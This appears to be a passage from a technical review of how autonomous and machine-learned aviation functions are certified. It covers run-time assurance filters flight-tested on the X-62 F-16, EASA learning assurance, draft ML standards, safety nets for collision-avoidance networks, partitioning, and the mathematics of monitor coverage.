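The search requires calculating how the predicted recovery would change if the current state were slightly different. For an aircraft model with eight variables, van Wijk and colleagues count 72 equations to integrate at every step, while blending needs only the eight that predict the recovery. They also warn that certification requirements may rule out solving a large optimisation problem in flight. Their compromise uses a formula to calculate the smallest λ that meets the barrier condition, and integrates 24 equations.

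Another difficulty is that a filter may command more than the aircraft can do. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated an optimising filter that avoided traffic and a geofence at the same time. They did not limit the acceleration and rotation the filter could command, and they note that cutting its output down to what the aircraft can do loses the formal guarantee. A blend avoids this problem because an average of two achievable commands is normally achievable too.

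A further objection is that a filter can interfere with the aircraft's existing controller. In *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, Autenrieb (2025) counted it as a major advantage that engineers can add such a filter without redesigning that controller. But Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) showed in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* that when a filter alters the controller's output, the aircraft no longer responds as the controller's designers intended, and the stability margins they established may not hold. Revalidating those margins in a certified system is expensive. The 2026 paper proposes filtering the target given to the controller instead, and reports that this kept a simulated missile within its limits. Guardrails avoids much of the problem on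 the F-16 because it sends load-factor and roll-rate requests to the aircraft's own control system, which moves the control surfaces.

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. They used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to let experimental software fly it. Over five flights, a human pilot completed 14 test points, deliberately pushing against the limits. The team counts all 14 as successes. To the team's knowledge, this was the first flight of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The paper's lead author is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops products from this research.

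The team set load-factor limits of 0.2 g and 4 g, and the pilot pulled back hard to request far more. Guardrails cut the request to the permitted range without blending. According to the model, this was enough, because the modelled aircraft never overshoots a commanded load factor. The real aircraft overshot by "fractions of a g" in all three load-factor tests that the team plotted. The overshoots were harmless, but they are a measured case of the aircraft crossing a limit that the model showed to be safe. The team suggests adding a margin to the limit or modelling the control system in more detail.

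The altitude test set a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. Starting just under 21,000 ft, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, and the aircraft crossed neither. When the pilot turned back towards the middle, λ fell quickly, so the filter did not resist this correction. λ stayed below 1 throughout, which the team presents as success in leaving the pilot some control. It also means the aircraft never reached the boundary of the implicit safe set, so this test did not exercise the full takeover on which the proof relies.

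The pilot flew straight at the geofence, and Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about 25 seconds the pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the restricted side, but λ was close to 1, so the aircraft barely responded. The filter made the takeover gradual, but near the fence it took about as much authority from the pilot as a switch would have.

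In one test of combined limits, the pilot approached the fence and the floor together, about five degrees nose-down. Guardrails rolled the aircraft to about 60 degrees and requested between 1 and 3 g to keep it above the floor, until the pilot took over and ended the test. In another, the pilot turned hard towards the fence for a second time while descending, then pulled up sharply at the floor. The filter allowed the pull-up but capped the request at 4 g. In a ten-minute test with repeated attempts to exceed all the limits, the aircraft never crossed the fence or floor.

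The filter had faults even where it kept the aircraft inside the limits. It began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed for nearly a minute as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the fallback. A steeper rise in λ or a stronger fallback would reduce the bobbing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more authority.

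Van Wijk and colleagues, who include two members of the Guardrails team, reproduced this oscillation in a simulation of an aircraft beside a geofence, and their calculated λ removed it. However, in the earlier racing-drone paper, a simulated pendulum oscillated under the optimising filter but not under the blend. Oscillation seems to depend on tuning and the task, so a maker would have to test for it whichever filter it chose.

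The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails does not control airspeed, and the team left the airspeed equation out of its model. An aircraft that gives up speed to stay above its floor may eventually stall. The list of limits was therefore incomplete, and the team proposes adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

### From a test pilot to an autonomous function

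Fourteen test points are far too few to establish a failure rate. Even if they were independent samples of ordinary use, they would show with 95% confidence only that the filter fails in fewer than about 19% of attempts. The argument for safety therefore depends on the proof, and the flights are useful mainly for checking the model used in the proof.

That model treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. In the 45-degree turn described above, an aircraft flying straight at the geofence needs about 32 seconds to become parallel to it. A steady wind of 20 m/s towards the fence would carry it 640 m further in that time. Guardrails keeps updating its prediction from the measured position, but the prediction still doesn't allow for future drift. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a remedy in which the designer assumes a largest possible disturbance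 and checks a region containing every path the disturbed aircraft could take, instead of a single path. The drawback is that the system usually intervenes earlier.

The flights had protections besides the filter. Calspan, a flight-research company that works on the aircraft, says in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* that a safety pilot is always aboard to disengage the test system. One of those pilots told The Air Current that engineers had left the aircraft's own "safety trips" unchanged for the AI-controlled flights, which kept the risk no higher than in normal F-16 flying. An airline aircraft that relied on the filter alone would need much stronger evidence that the filter works.

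A human gave all the commands in the Guardrails tests. In principle, the proof covers commands from any source, but it assumes the requested command changes smoothly with the aircraft's state. A route planner that switches from a left turn to a right turn after a tiny change in position breaks this assumption. A pilot also feels the aircraft resist and can respond, but a learned function may never have been trained with a filter.

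*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) provides some evidence from simulation about learned functions. About 65 delivery drones per run shared crossing and merging routes, and a learned policy kept them apart by telling each one to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Zongo and Wei then corrupted the satellite positions by up to 60 m in each direction to make dangerous encounters look safe. Filtering the policy's commands with a barrier function barely changed how often drones passed within 100 m of each other. Giving the policy a worst-case estimate of the other drones' positions, without filtering its commands, reduced the number of these encounters by 90%.

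The filter in this simulation was weaker than Guardrails because it had no verified fallback. When none of the three speed commands met its condition, it chose the one that came closest. The result shows that a barrier condition by itself can add very little to a learned policy, but it is not evidence against blending with a proven escape manoeuvre. The more successful method does not check what the policy does with the corrected positions, so for certification the maker would have to prove that the policy itself is safe.

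## Proving the autonomous function itself before flight

Once an aircraft has touched down and slowed, it can no longer go around. If a camera is its only means of finding the centreline, a conventional autopilot cannot take over from the network either, because it would have no other way to find the centreline. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision avoidance system's advice to pilots as a last resort against a mid-air collision, so by the time a monitor rejected that advice there might be no safe manoeuvre left. In both cases the maker therefore has to show before flight that the function itself works.

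People who take this position also object to excusing a function from scrutiny because something else guards it. A monitor checks only the limits its designers thought of, and how reliable it must be depends on how often the function goes wrong, which nobody can estimate without studying the function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction in rigour merely because a learned component is one part of a larger system. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the industry standard for learned functions, is blunter: a deployed model is software, and it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. (EUROCAE is the European body for aviation equipment standards.)

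### Learning assurance, step by step

For EASA, such scrutiny consists mainly of learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, handle inputs that were not in its training data (generalisation) and tolerate disturbed inputs (robustness).

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of increasingly large parts of the system. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for machine learning. Engineers first work down from requirements to data and training and back up to a verified model, then down to the software and hardware that will run the model on board and back up to tests of the complete system.

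*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the **operational design domain** from the broader **operational domain**, which describes the conditions for the whole system. For the fog landing, the operational domain might include runways at least 30 metres wide and visibility down to 300 metres. The operational design domain has to translate those conditions into properties of the network's input, such as the runway's width in pixels and the contrast between paint and tarmac. It needs the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. Developers use it to decide what data to collect, estimate how well the model generalises and specify what should happen when an input falls outside it. EASA asks applicants to trace the operational design domain's parameters to the operational domain but prescribes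 no method.

**Data requirements.** Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) distinguish complete data from representative data in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Data are complete if they contain all the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if those conditions occur in the proportions that the operational design domain prescribes. Adding one wet night landing to a hundred thousand dry daytime ones might make the data more complete but would hardly make them more representative.

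EASA sets no numerical threshold for representativeness. It anticipates standard statistical tests, but in an earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace such a test could reject data that visibly matched the target. Stefani and colleagues found one of these tests, chi-squared, unsuitable for very large data sets. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

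Here p is the prescribed share of each condition and q is its share in the data. D is zero when the two match. The team rates a D below 0.05 as excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a failure. It offers these figures only as engineering guidance.

Suppose the domain calls for 20% of landings to be at night, but only 5% of those in the data are. Then D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05), or about 0.14. That counts as good, although the data have only a quarter of the night landings they should. A maker would have to set a stricter threshold for any condition in which the network performs badly. The method also examines one parameter at a time, so data with the right shares of night landings and rainy landings could still contain no landings on rainy nights. A separate completeness check on pairs of conditions would catch that gap, but it could still miss a lack of rainy night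 landings with a crosswind.

**Training.** Developers train the model on one part of the data, use a second part to compare versions and keep a third for the final test. EASA's guidance focuses on offline supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct answer for each example and fix the weights before flight. They must record the data, settings and training runs behind every version so that an investigator can trace an error to its source. EASA prefers evidence about the finished model, and a developer who claims that the training process reliably produces a safe model must also qualify the training tools.

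EASA wants a quantified limit on a machine-learning model's errors with new inputs. Developers can calculate a theoretical limit from the size of the network and the amount of training data, but EASA acknowledges that for large networks these limits are usually too loose to be useful. Developers can instead test the network on new images. If it makes no errors on 30,000 independent test images, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 image in 10,000. A camera taking ten images a second produces 10,000 in about 17 minutes, so the flight software would still have to tolerate occasional errors. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for concrete ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives.

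Robustness evidence covers small disturbances and adverse conditions. For a given image, a verification tool might prove that changing the brightness by up to 2% never moves the estimated position by more than half a metre. The proof applies only to that image and its close variants.

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller processor in the aircraft, perhaps with less precise arithmetic. They have to show that the conversion has not degraded the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that developers can verify this only after integrating the software and hardware items. If developers later change the processor, they have to work out which evidence is still valid.

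### A joint standard still in draft

The committee from SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 to turn these ideas into a standard that both European and American regulators could accept. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, treats one or more models and the data processing they need as a single unit, called the machine learning constituent. The existing system standard, ARP4754B, assigns requirements and a DAL to that unit, and DO-178C still governs the code that runs it. The new standard covers the work between these two levels, with objectives for data, model design, verification and the transfer to aircraft hardware. These objectives become stricter as the possible harm increases.

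The first issue of the standard will cover only models trained by supervised learning that do not keep learning in service, and only up to DAL C. Applicants cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment places at DAL A or B, such as the fog landing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security.

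The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027. The delay matters because EASA wanted the standard in time to support its own proposed AI rules, which in September were still awaiting responses to public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

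The FAA is instead concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the resulting model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

### An argument for a DAL A runway-alignment system

Researchers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova have tried to build a safety argument at the level that the draft standard excludes. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) bases the argument on the Overarching Properties, three properties that a product must have to count as safe. The FAA and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit.

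| Property | What it means | What the argument requires for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what is wanted | Correct, complete and verifiable requirements, and training data that suit the foreseeable operating conditions |
| Correctness | The product does what the specification demands in those conditions | Sound training, then verification of both the trained model and its on-board version on separate data |
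| Innocuity | Anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm | Identification of every failure condition, and a requirement that mitigates each one |

The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, each feeding its own input filter and neural network. The filter rejects images unlike those in the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates, determines a correction and sends it to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues judge that a failure could be catastrophic whether or not a person is supervising, so they assume DAL A.

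Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify the weights that cannot be traced to any requirement. The researchers therefore try to list every behaviour of the network that could contribute to an accident, including a wrong answer to a normal image. They regard such errors as expected of any model of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with the standards committee's "correct or incorrect". Because no requirement on the network can rule these errors out, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

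The case for the network therefore depends partly on a monitor outside it. The monitor compares the networks' estimates, which helps only if the networks make different mistakes. The study does not require the three networks to differ in design or training data. If all three were trained on similar images, they might all mistake the same line of fresh tar for the centreline. A person or another system must also act on the monitor's announcement. With no supervisor on board, the safety case needs a further step to cover that response, which the study leaves open.

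The available evidence is far from what DAL A would require. The team used an existing network trained on simulated images from a camera on the right wing of one type of Cessna on one runway. Its creators had shrunk each image to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values so that a verification tool could handle it. The training set had about 179,000 images, divided almost evenly between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The mean squared error on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error of 68.9 at night. Balancing the training data therefore removed most of the night error, but night images remained harder even when they made up about a quarter of the training set.

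Paul and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their argument. Their premises are templates, and a manufacturer would have to produce the evidence for them. They concede that it is hard to prove that anyone has identified all the failure conditions, although the Innocuity argument depends on it. They do not know how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to design the filter, or how to test efficiently whether data are representative. They also cannot give a network a failure probability, as engineers do for a sensor. A safety assessor would need that probability to compare the design with the target for catastrophic failures. The sample system requirement is also incomplete, since it covers the aircraft's angle to the centreline but not its sideways position.

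### Proving properties of collision-avoidance networks

Stronger proof is possible for a small network with a few numerical inputs. The best-studied example is ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They calculated a score for every piece of advice in every state and stored the scores in a table. The system picks the advice with the highest score for the current state.

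The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A much reduced version still needs about 4 GiB, while a recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in a few megabytes, but it may get some entries wrong, and one wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the intruder.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex and used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the system. One such property might be that the network never advises a left turn when an intruder is close on the left. Unlike a test, the proof covers every combination of input values in the stated region.

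These proofs are difficult because they require so much computation. The networks use units that pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any one combination of passing and blocking units, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula, but a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex rules out many of them without examining each one, yet the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Other tools calculate a region that is certain to contain every possible output. They can be faster, but the region usually also includes outputs the network can't produce, so they sometimes fail to confirm a property that is true. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance that found no existing tool both complete and scalable.

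A network can be proven to satisfy all ten properties and still give wrong advice in a situation that none of them covers. A missing limit leaves a similar gap in run-time assurance.

### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net closes this gap by using the entire table as the specification. The net is a second, much shorter table that holds the correct answer for every input on which the network is wrong. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), released the first open-source safety nets in 2026, using two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

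The horizontal table consists of 40 grids, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five possible previous advisories. Each grid has its own network and covers 32 distances to the intruder, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which makes 53,792 points. The vertical system has nine grids of about four million points each.

The developers train each network on every point in its grid. They hold back no test data, because no unseen entries exist and the aim is for the network to memorise the data. They then run the network on every point again and compare its advice with the table's. Wherever the two differ, they store the point and the correct advice in the safety net.

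In flight, the software rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point. If the safety net contains that point, the software gives the stored advice; otherwise it uses the network's advice. This proves the advice correct at every grid point, because either the comparison found the network to be right there or the safety net holds the right answer. The same proof works for an inaccurate network, which needs a larger safety net.

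| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety nets | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from 4 GiB | About 860 times | About 18 times |

Total size thus falls by almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and by more than one for the vertical. Checking every point in the vertical system's grids would take under half an hour on the team's workstation, which needs about 46 microseconds to produce one piece of advice. ACAS X updates its advice once a second, so even a much slower aircraft computer would have ample time. A maker would need to repeat the point-by-point comparison on that computer, since a small difference in rounding could change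 which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

The memory savings are less impressive than they look because the 4 GiB figure is for ACAS X, and the simplified systems have far fewer states. The horizontal one, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the correct advice at every grid point, using one byte for each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical, in both cases less than the networks with their safety nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would bring the vertical system down to about 20 MiB. They also say that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than theirs, with over a billion states in each part of the horizontal system. The method might well save memory at that scale, but nobody has yet shown what share of a table that large a network would get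 right.

The correctness result does not depend on the size. The researchers argue that it meets EASA's demand for a limit on generalisation error in the most direct way, because the error over the whole grid is zero.

### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The bearings in the horizontal system are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, a shift of 4.5 degrees puts the intruder about 1,650 feet to one side of its true position. The original system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring points, while the DLR version uses the advice for the nearest point. Near the line where the best advice changes from a left turn to a right turn, the two systems may give different advice even though they agree at every grid point.

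An earlier design by Damour and colleagues (2021) covered the space between the points. They divided it into boxes and used formal verification to check whether all the advice the network could give within a box was consistent with the table. If the tools could not confirm this, the box went into the safety net. The guarantee therefore held for continuous regions, but only in a small part of the problem, because the researchers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only a time to closest approach of zero. Even this restricted version required 304,000 boxes. The DLR team covers all the times to closest approach in its tables but proves agreement only at the points, and leaves the extension to continuous regions for future work.

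Both designs need the correct answer for every input before anyone trains the network. Collision avoidance meets this condition because engineers had already calculated the table, and the network only has to compress it. If they wrongly assumed that intruders never turn sharply, the network and its safety net will reproduce the mistake.

Camera-based perception has no such table. Even the tiny images in the runway-alignment study have 128 grey values with 256 possible shades each, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, too many for any computer to check. More fundamentally, no existing rule gives the right answer for each image, which is why developers train a network. They could test the network on every labelled image they have and store its mistakes, but the next landing would produce new images.

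## Separating the autonomous function from flight-critical systems

A manufacturer that can't prove that a learned function is safe or limit its behavior can still choose which decisions the function makes. For example, a drone searching farmland for a missing walker needs software to keep it level and a planner to decide which field to search next. If the planner picks the wrong field, the search takes longer, but the drone stays in the air. Supporters of separation would restrict autonomy to decisions like this one, where the rest of the aircraft can keep flying safely after a failure.

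The safety argument then rests on how little harm a wrong decision can do, so the developer does not have to show that wrong decisions are rare. Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function is at DAL D because a pilot reads its suggestion and decides whether to follow it. The developer can also update such a function often, because a new version can do no more harm than the old one.

This approach excludes many of the most useful functions. The fog-landing network has to steer within metres of the ground, and a collision-avoidance function that could make only gentle turns would be of little use. Decisions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. A route planner that accepts one reasonable detour after another may leave the aircraft short of fuel, so the safety assessment has to consider sequences of decisions as well as single ones.

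### How to keep a fault from spreading

Partitioning means separating software or hardware so that a fault in one part cannot corrupt another part or deprive it of computing time. On a shared computer, the operating system does this, and in aircraft it often follows a standard called ARINC 653. It gives each program its own area of memory and blocks attempts to write anywhere else. It also runs the programs on a fixed schedule. In a cycle of 50 milliseconds, flight control might have the first 20, the monitor the next 10 and the route planner the last 20. If the planner is still calculating when its time is up, the operating system suspends it and flight control starts on time. Processors with several cores are harder to partition because programs running at the same moment compete for the same memory, so a large neural network could slow flight control down even without changing any of its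 data.

Separate hardware avoids that competition. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) puts the mission software on one computer, flight control on a redundant pair, and the monitor on its own unit. The monitor also has a dedicated channel to the flight computers, because a flood of messages on the ordinary data bus could block a safety command. The extra hardware adds weight, and the design is for drones above about 10 kg.

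The two sides usually still have to communicate. The safest link is one-way, with flight control sending the aircraft's position to the planner and the planner only displaying suggestions on someone's screen. If the planner sends commands, an assured component, much like ASTM's input manager, has to check each one before flight control acts on it. Without a terrain map, a check of format, range and age would still accept a valid waypoint on the wrong side of a hill.

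Limits on command authority restrict how much harm an accepted command can do, and how quickly. Suppose an aircraft flies at 100 m/s and flight control lets the planner turn it at most 10 degrees away from an approved straight route. The aircraft can move sideways from the route at no more than about 17 m/s, so even the worst command takes nearly a minute to carry it a kilometre off the route, leaving time for another system or a supervisor to act. The assured software has to enforce the limit, because a limit that the planner applies to itself is lost when the planner fails.

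Drones with nobody aboard can also end the flight. An independent termination path might consist of a separate radio receiver, a battery and a device that cuts the motors or opens a parachute. It helps with containment, which means keeping the drone inside its permitted area, called the operational volume. For higher-risk surroundings, such as a crowd next to that volume, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023) limits the probability of leaving it to less than 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. In addition, no single failure may take the drone beyond the ground buffer around the volume.

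If the autopilot would stray out once in 1,000 hours, a termination path that works more than nine times in ten meets the numerical limit. To meet the single-failure rule, the path must not depend on the autopilot's battery or satellite receiver. EASA does not count software errors as failures. Instead, it requires software whose errors could directly take the drone outside the buffer to follow a recognised development standard. A manufacturer with an independent termination path can argue that errors in the planner no longer do so directly. The risk to people underneath when the drone comes down is a separate matter.

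### The split in American combat drones

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, and their software separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* explains that flight autonomy handles take-off, following a flight path and landing. Mission autonomy makes the tactical decisions, such as how to reroute around a no-fly zone. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines the interfaces. The aircraft makers have to integrate the two, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

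In February 2026, General Atomics said its YFQ-42A had flown with mission software from Collins Aerospace and had followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours (Air Force Times, *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026). In June, the Air Force ordered production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril and chose six companies to compete for the mission software. It aims to name a primary supplier in summer 2027 (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). In October, an F-22 directed Anduril's YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, 2026). On 1 December, Stassis reported that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target (*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*,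 2026).

The official reason for the split is procurement. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes mission autonomy as "software sold separately", which lets the service update it easily and avoid depending on one supplier. Shield AI (2026), one of the competing developers, adds that the split makes integration less risky. But a common interface does not by itself make the aircraft safe. General Atomics praised its integration because the drone carried out the mission software's commands precisely. A safety argument based on separation also needs evidence that flight control will refuse a dangerous command, such as one that would fly the aircraft into a hillside.

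Separation also gives no protection against faults on the flight-control side. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April, without injuring anyone. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The fault was therefore on the flight-control side. Separation makes the proof of safety depend entirely on that side, where conventional software can also be wrong.

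### How far the DAL can fall

Separation helps with certification when it lowers the DAL of the autonomous function. DO-178C covers partitioning and safety monitoring as separate architectural techniques, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) notes that DO-178C expanded and clarified the definition of partitioning.

Under DO-178C, a partitioned program must not be able to alter another program's code, data or inputs and outputs, and it may use a shared processor only during its scheduled time. The software that enforces the partition must have a DAL at least as high as that of the most critical program it separates. If an operating system runs a DAL D planner and DAL A flight control on the same processor, the operating system must therefore be DAL A, but the planner can stay at DAL D.

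Partitioning does not protect against a planner that stays within its memory and time limits but sends a dangerous command. A safety monitor can catch such commands. DO-178C lets developers assign monitored software the level that matches loss of the function, rather than its misbehavior. The monitor must be at the level of the worst failure condition it guards against. It must also detect its intended faults under all necessary conditions, and the failure that causes the hazard must not disable it.

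During the approach in fog, undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic, but losing the guidance may only require a go-around. If the safety assessment classifies that loss as major, the network's software could be DAL C. After touchdown, losing the guidance may also be catastrophic. In that case, a monitor that can only switch the network off would not justify a lower DAL for the network's software.

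ARP4754B, the standard for aircraft and systems, approaches the same question through groups of components. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, a 2008 presentation from the FAA Software & AEH Conference, defines a functional failure set as a member, or a specific group of members, whose misbehaviour leads to a top-level failure condition. If an accident requires both the planner and the monitor to go wrong, the two form one set. When a set has several independent members, they need not all have the highest design assurance level. The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, gave two options for which members take the higher levels and set a minimum level for the rest.

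| Failure condition | One member carries most of the burden | Two members share it | Floor for any other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B and B | C |
| Hazardous | B | C and C | D |
| Major | C | D and D | E |

A member may still need a higher level than the floor if its errors alone could do serious harm. The members' requirements and development also have to be independent, because two teams working from the same mistaken requirement will make the same error. AFuzion's *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, from a company that sells training in the standard, lists changes to DAL assignment among the current edition's updates, so an applicant has to check these floors against ARP4754B before relying on them.

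If the minimum assurance levels in the 2010 rules still apply, they limit what run-time assurance can achieve. ASTM's standard allows an autonomous function with no assurance, while the 2010 rules require at least DAL C for any function that contributes to a catastrophic failure condition, however good its monitor is. Developing the fog-landing network to DAL C would at least bring it within the scope of the draft industry standard for learned functions. But this may not be an option in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the surrounding system cannot be used there to lower the assurance level a learned component needs.

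### How much the monitor may miss

Whatever the DALs, the maker also has to show that the combination of function, monitor and fallback meets the target frequency. If the autonomous function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour) and the failure condition is hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 may get past the monitor and fallback.

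Monitor coverage, C, is the share of dangerous failures that the monitor detects in time. Let β be the share of function failures that also disable the monitor (the common-cause failures), and q the chance that the fallback fails when the monitor calls on it. The rate of accidents is then

R = λ[β + (1 − β)(1 − C) + (1 − β)Cq]

The three terms cover failures that also disable the monitor, failures that a working monitor misses, and failures that the monitor detects but the fallback cannot handle.

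| Coverage C | Common-cause share β | Fallback failure q | Accidents per hour | Within 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| 0.99999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| 0.9995 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| 0.9995 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |

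A better monitor does not make up for too many common-cause faults. The three shares roughly add when they are small, and their sum must stay below one in 1,000. In the third row, the monitor misses only one failure in 100,000, but the design still fails the requirement because common-cause faults alone use up the whole allowance.

A monitor can also fail undetected before it is needed. If this happens once in 10,000 hours and the crew tests the monitor every 10 hours, it is out of action for an average of one hour in 2,000, which alone uses half the allowance.

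Coverage is as hard to demonstrate as a low failure rate. By the rule of three, a maker needs about 3,000 independent dangerous failures, all of them detected, to show coverage of 0.999 with 95% confidence. At one failure in 10,000 hours, collecting them in flight would take 30 million hours, the same time needed to test the complete aircraft against the target. Engineers therefore inject faults instead, but the result is valid only to the extent that the injected faults match real ones. Measured coverage is often well below 0.999.

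### A drone swarm at three assurance levels

Giacomossi and colleagues at Mälardalen University applied this reasoning in August to a swarm of six-rotor drones on a search-and-rescue mission beyond the operator's sight. They classify the uncontrolled crash of one drone as hazardous. Each drone has a DAL B monitor, DAL C flight control on two channels, and DAL D swarm logic that divides the search area among the drones.

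The monitor enforces three rules, called contracts. If a motor's speed differs too much from the commanded speed, or the battery voltage is too low, the monitor limits how fast the drone may fly. If satellite navigation becomes too imprecise, the drone lands, and if it loses contact with the swarm, it returns to base. The monitor also passes a summary of the drone's health to the swarm logic, so that healthy drones can take over a faulty drone's tasks. In the worked scenario, a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds. Within 100 milliseconds of the fault, it has changed the motor control and limited the drone's speed, and within 500 milliseconds, neighbouring drones have divided up the work.

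For the required coverage, the team assumes that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails undetected at 10⁻⁸ per hour:

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷, so C > 0.9991

The required coverage depends heavily on the first assumption. It would have to exceed 0.99991 if the flight computer were ten times worse, but only 0.991 if it were ten times better.

This is a paper analysis of a design that nobody has yet tested on hardware. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that only fault injection could verify the coverage, and that their model leaves out common-cause failures such as a shared power supply or clock. They describe a coverage of 0.9991 as consistent with DAL B hardware, but a DAL does not imply any particular coverage.

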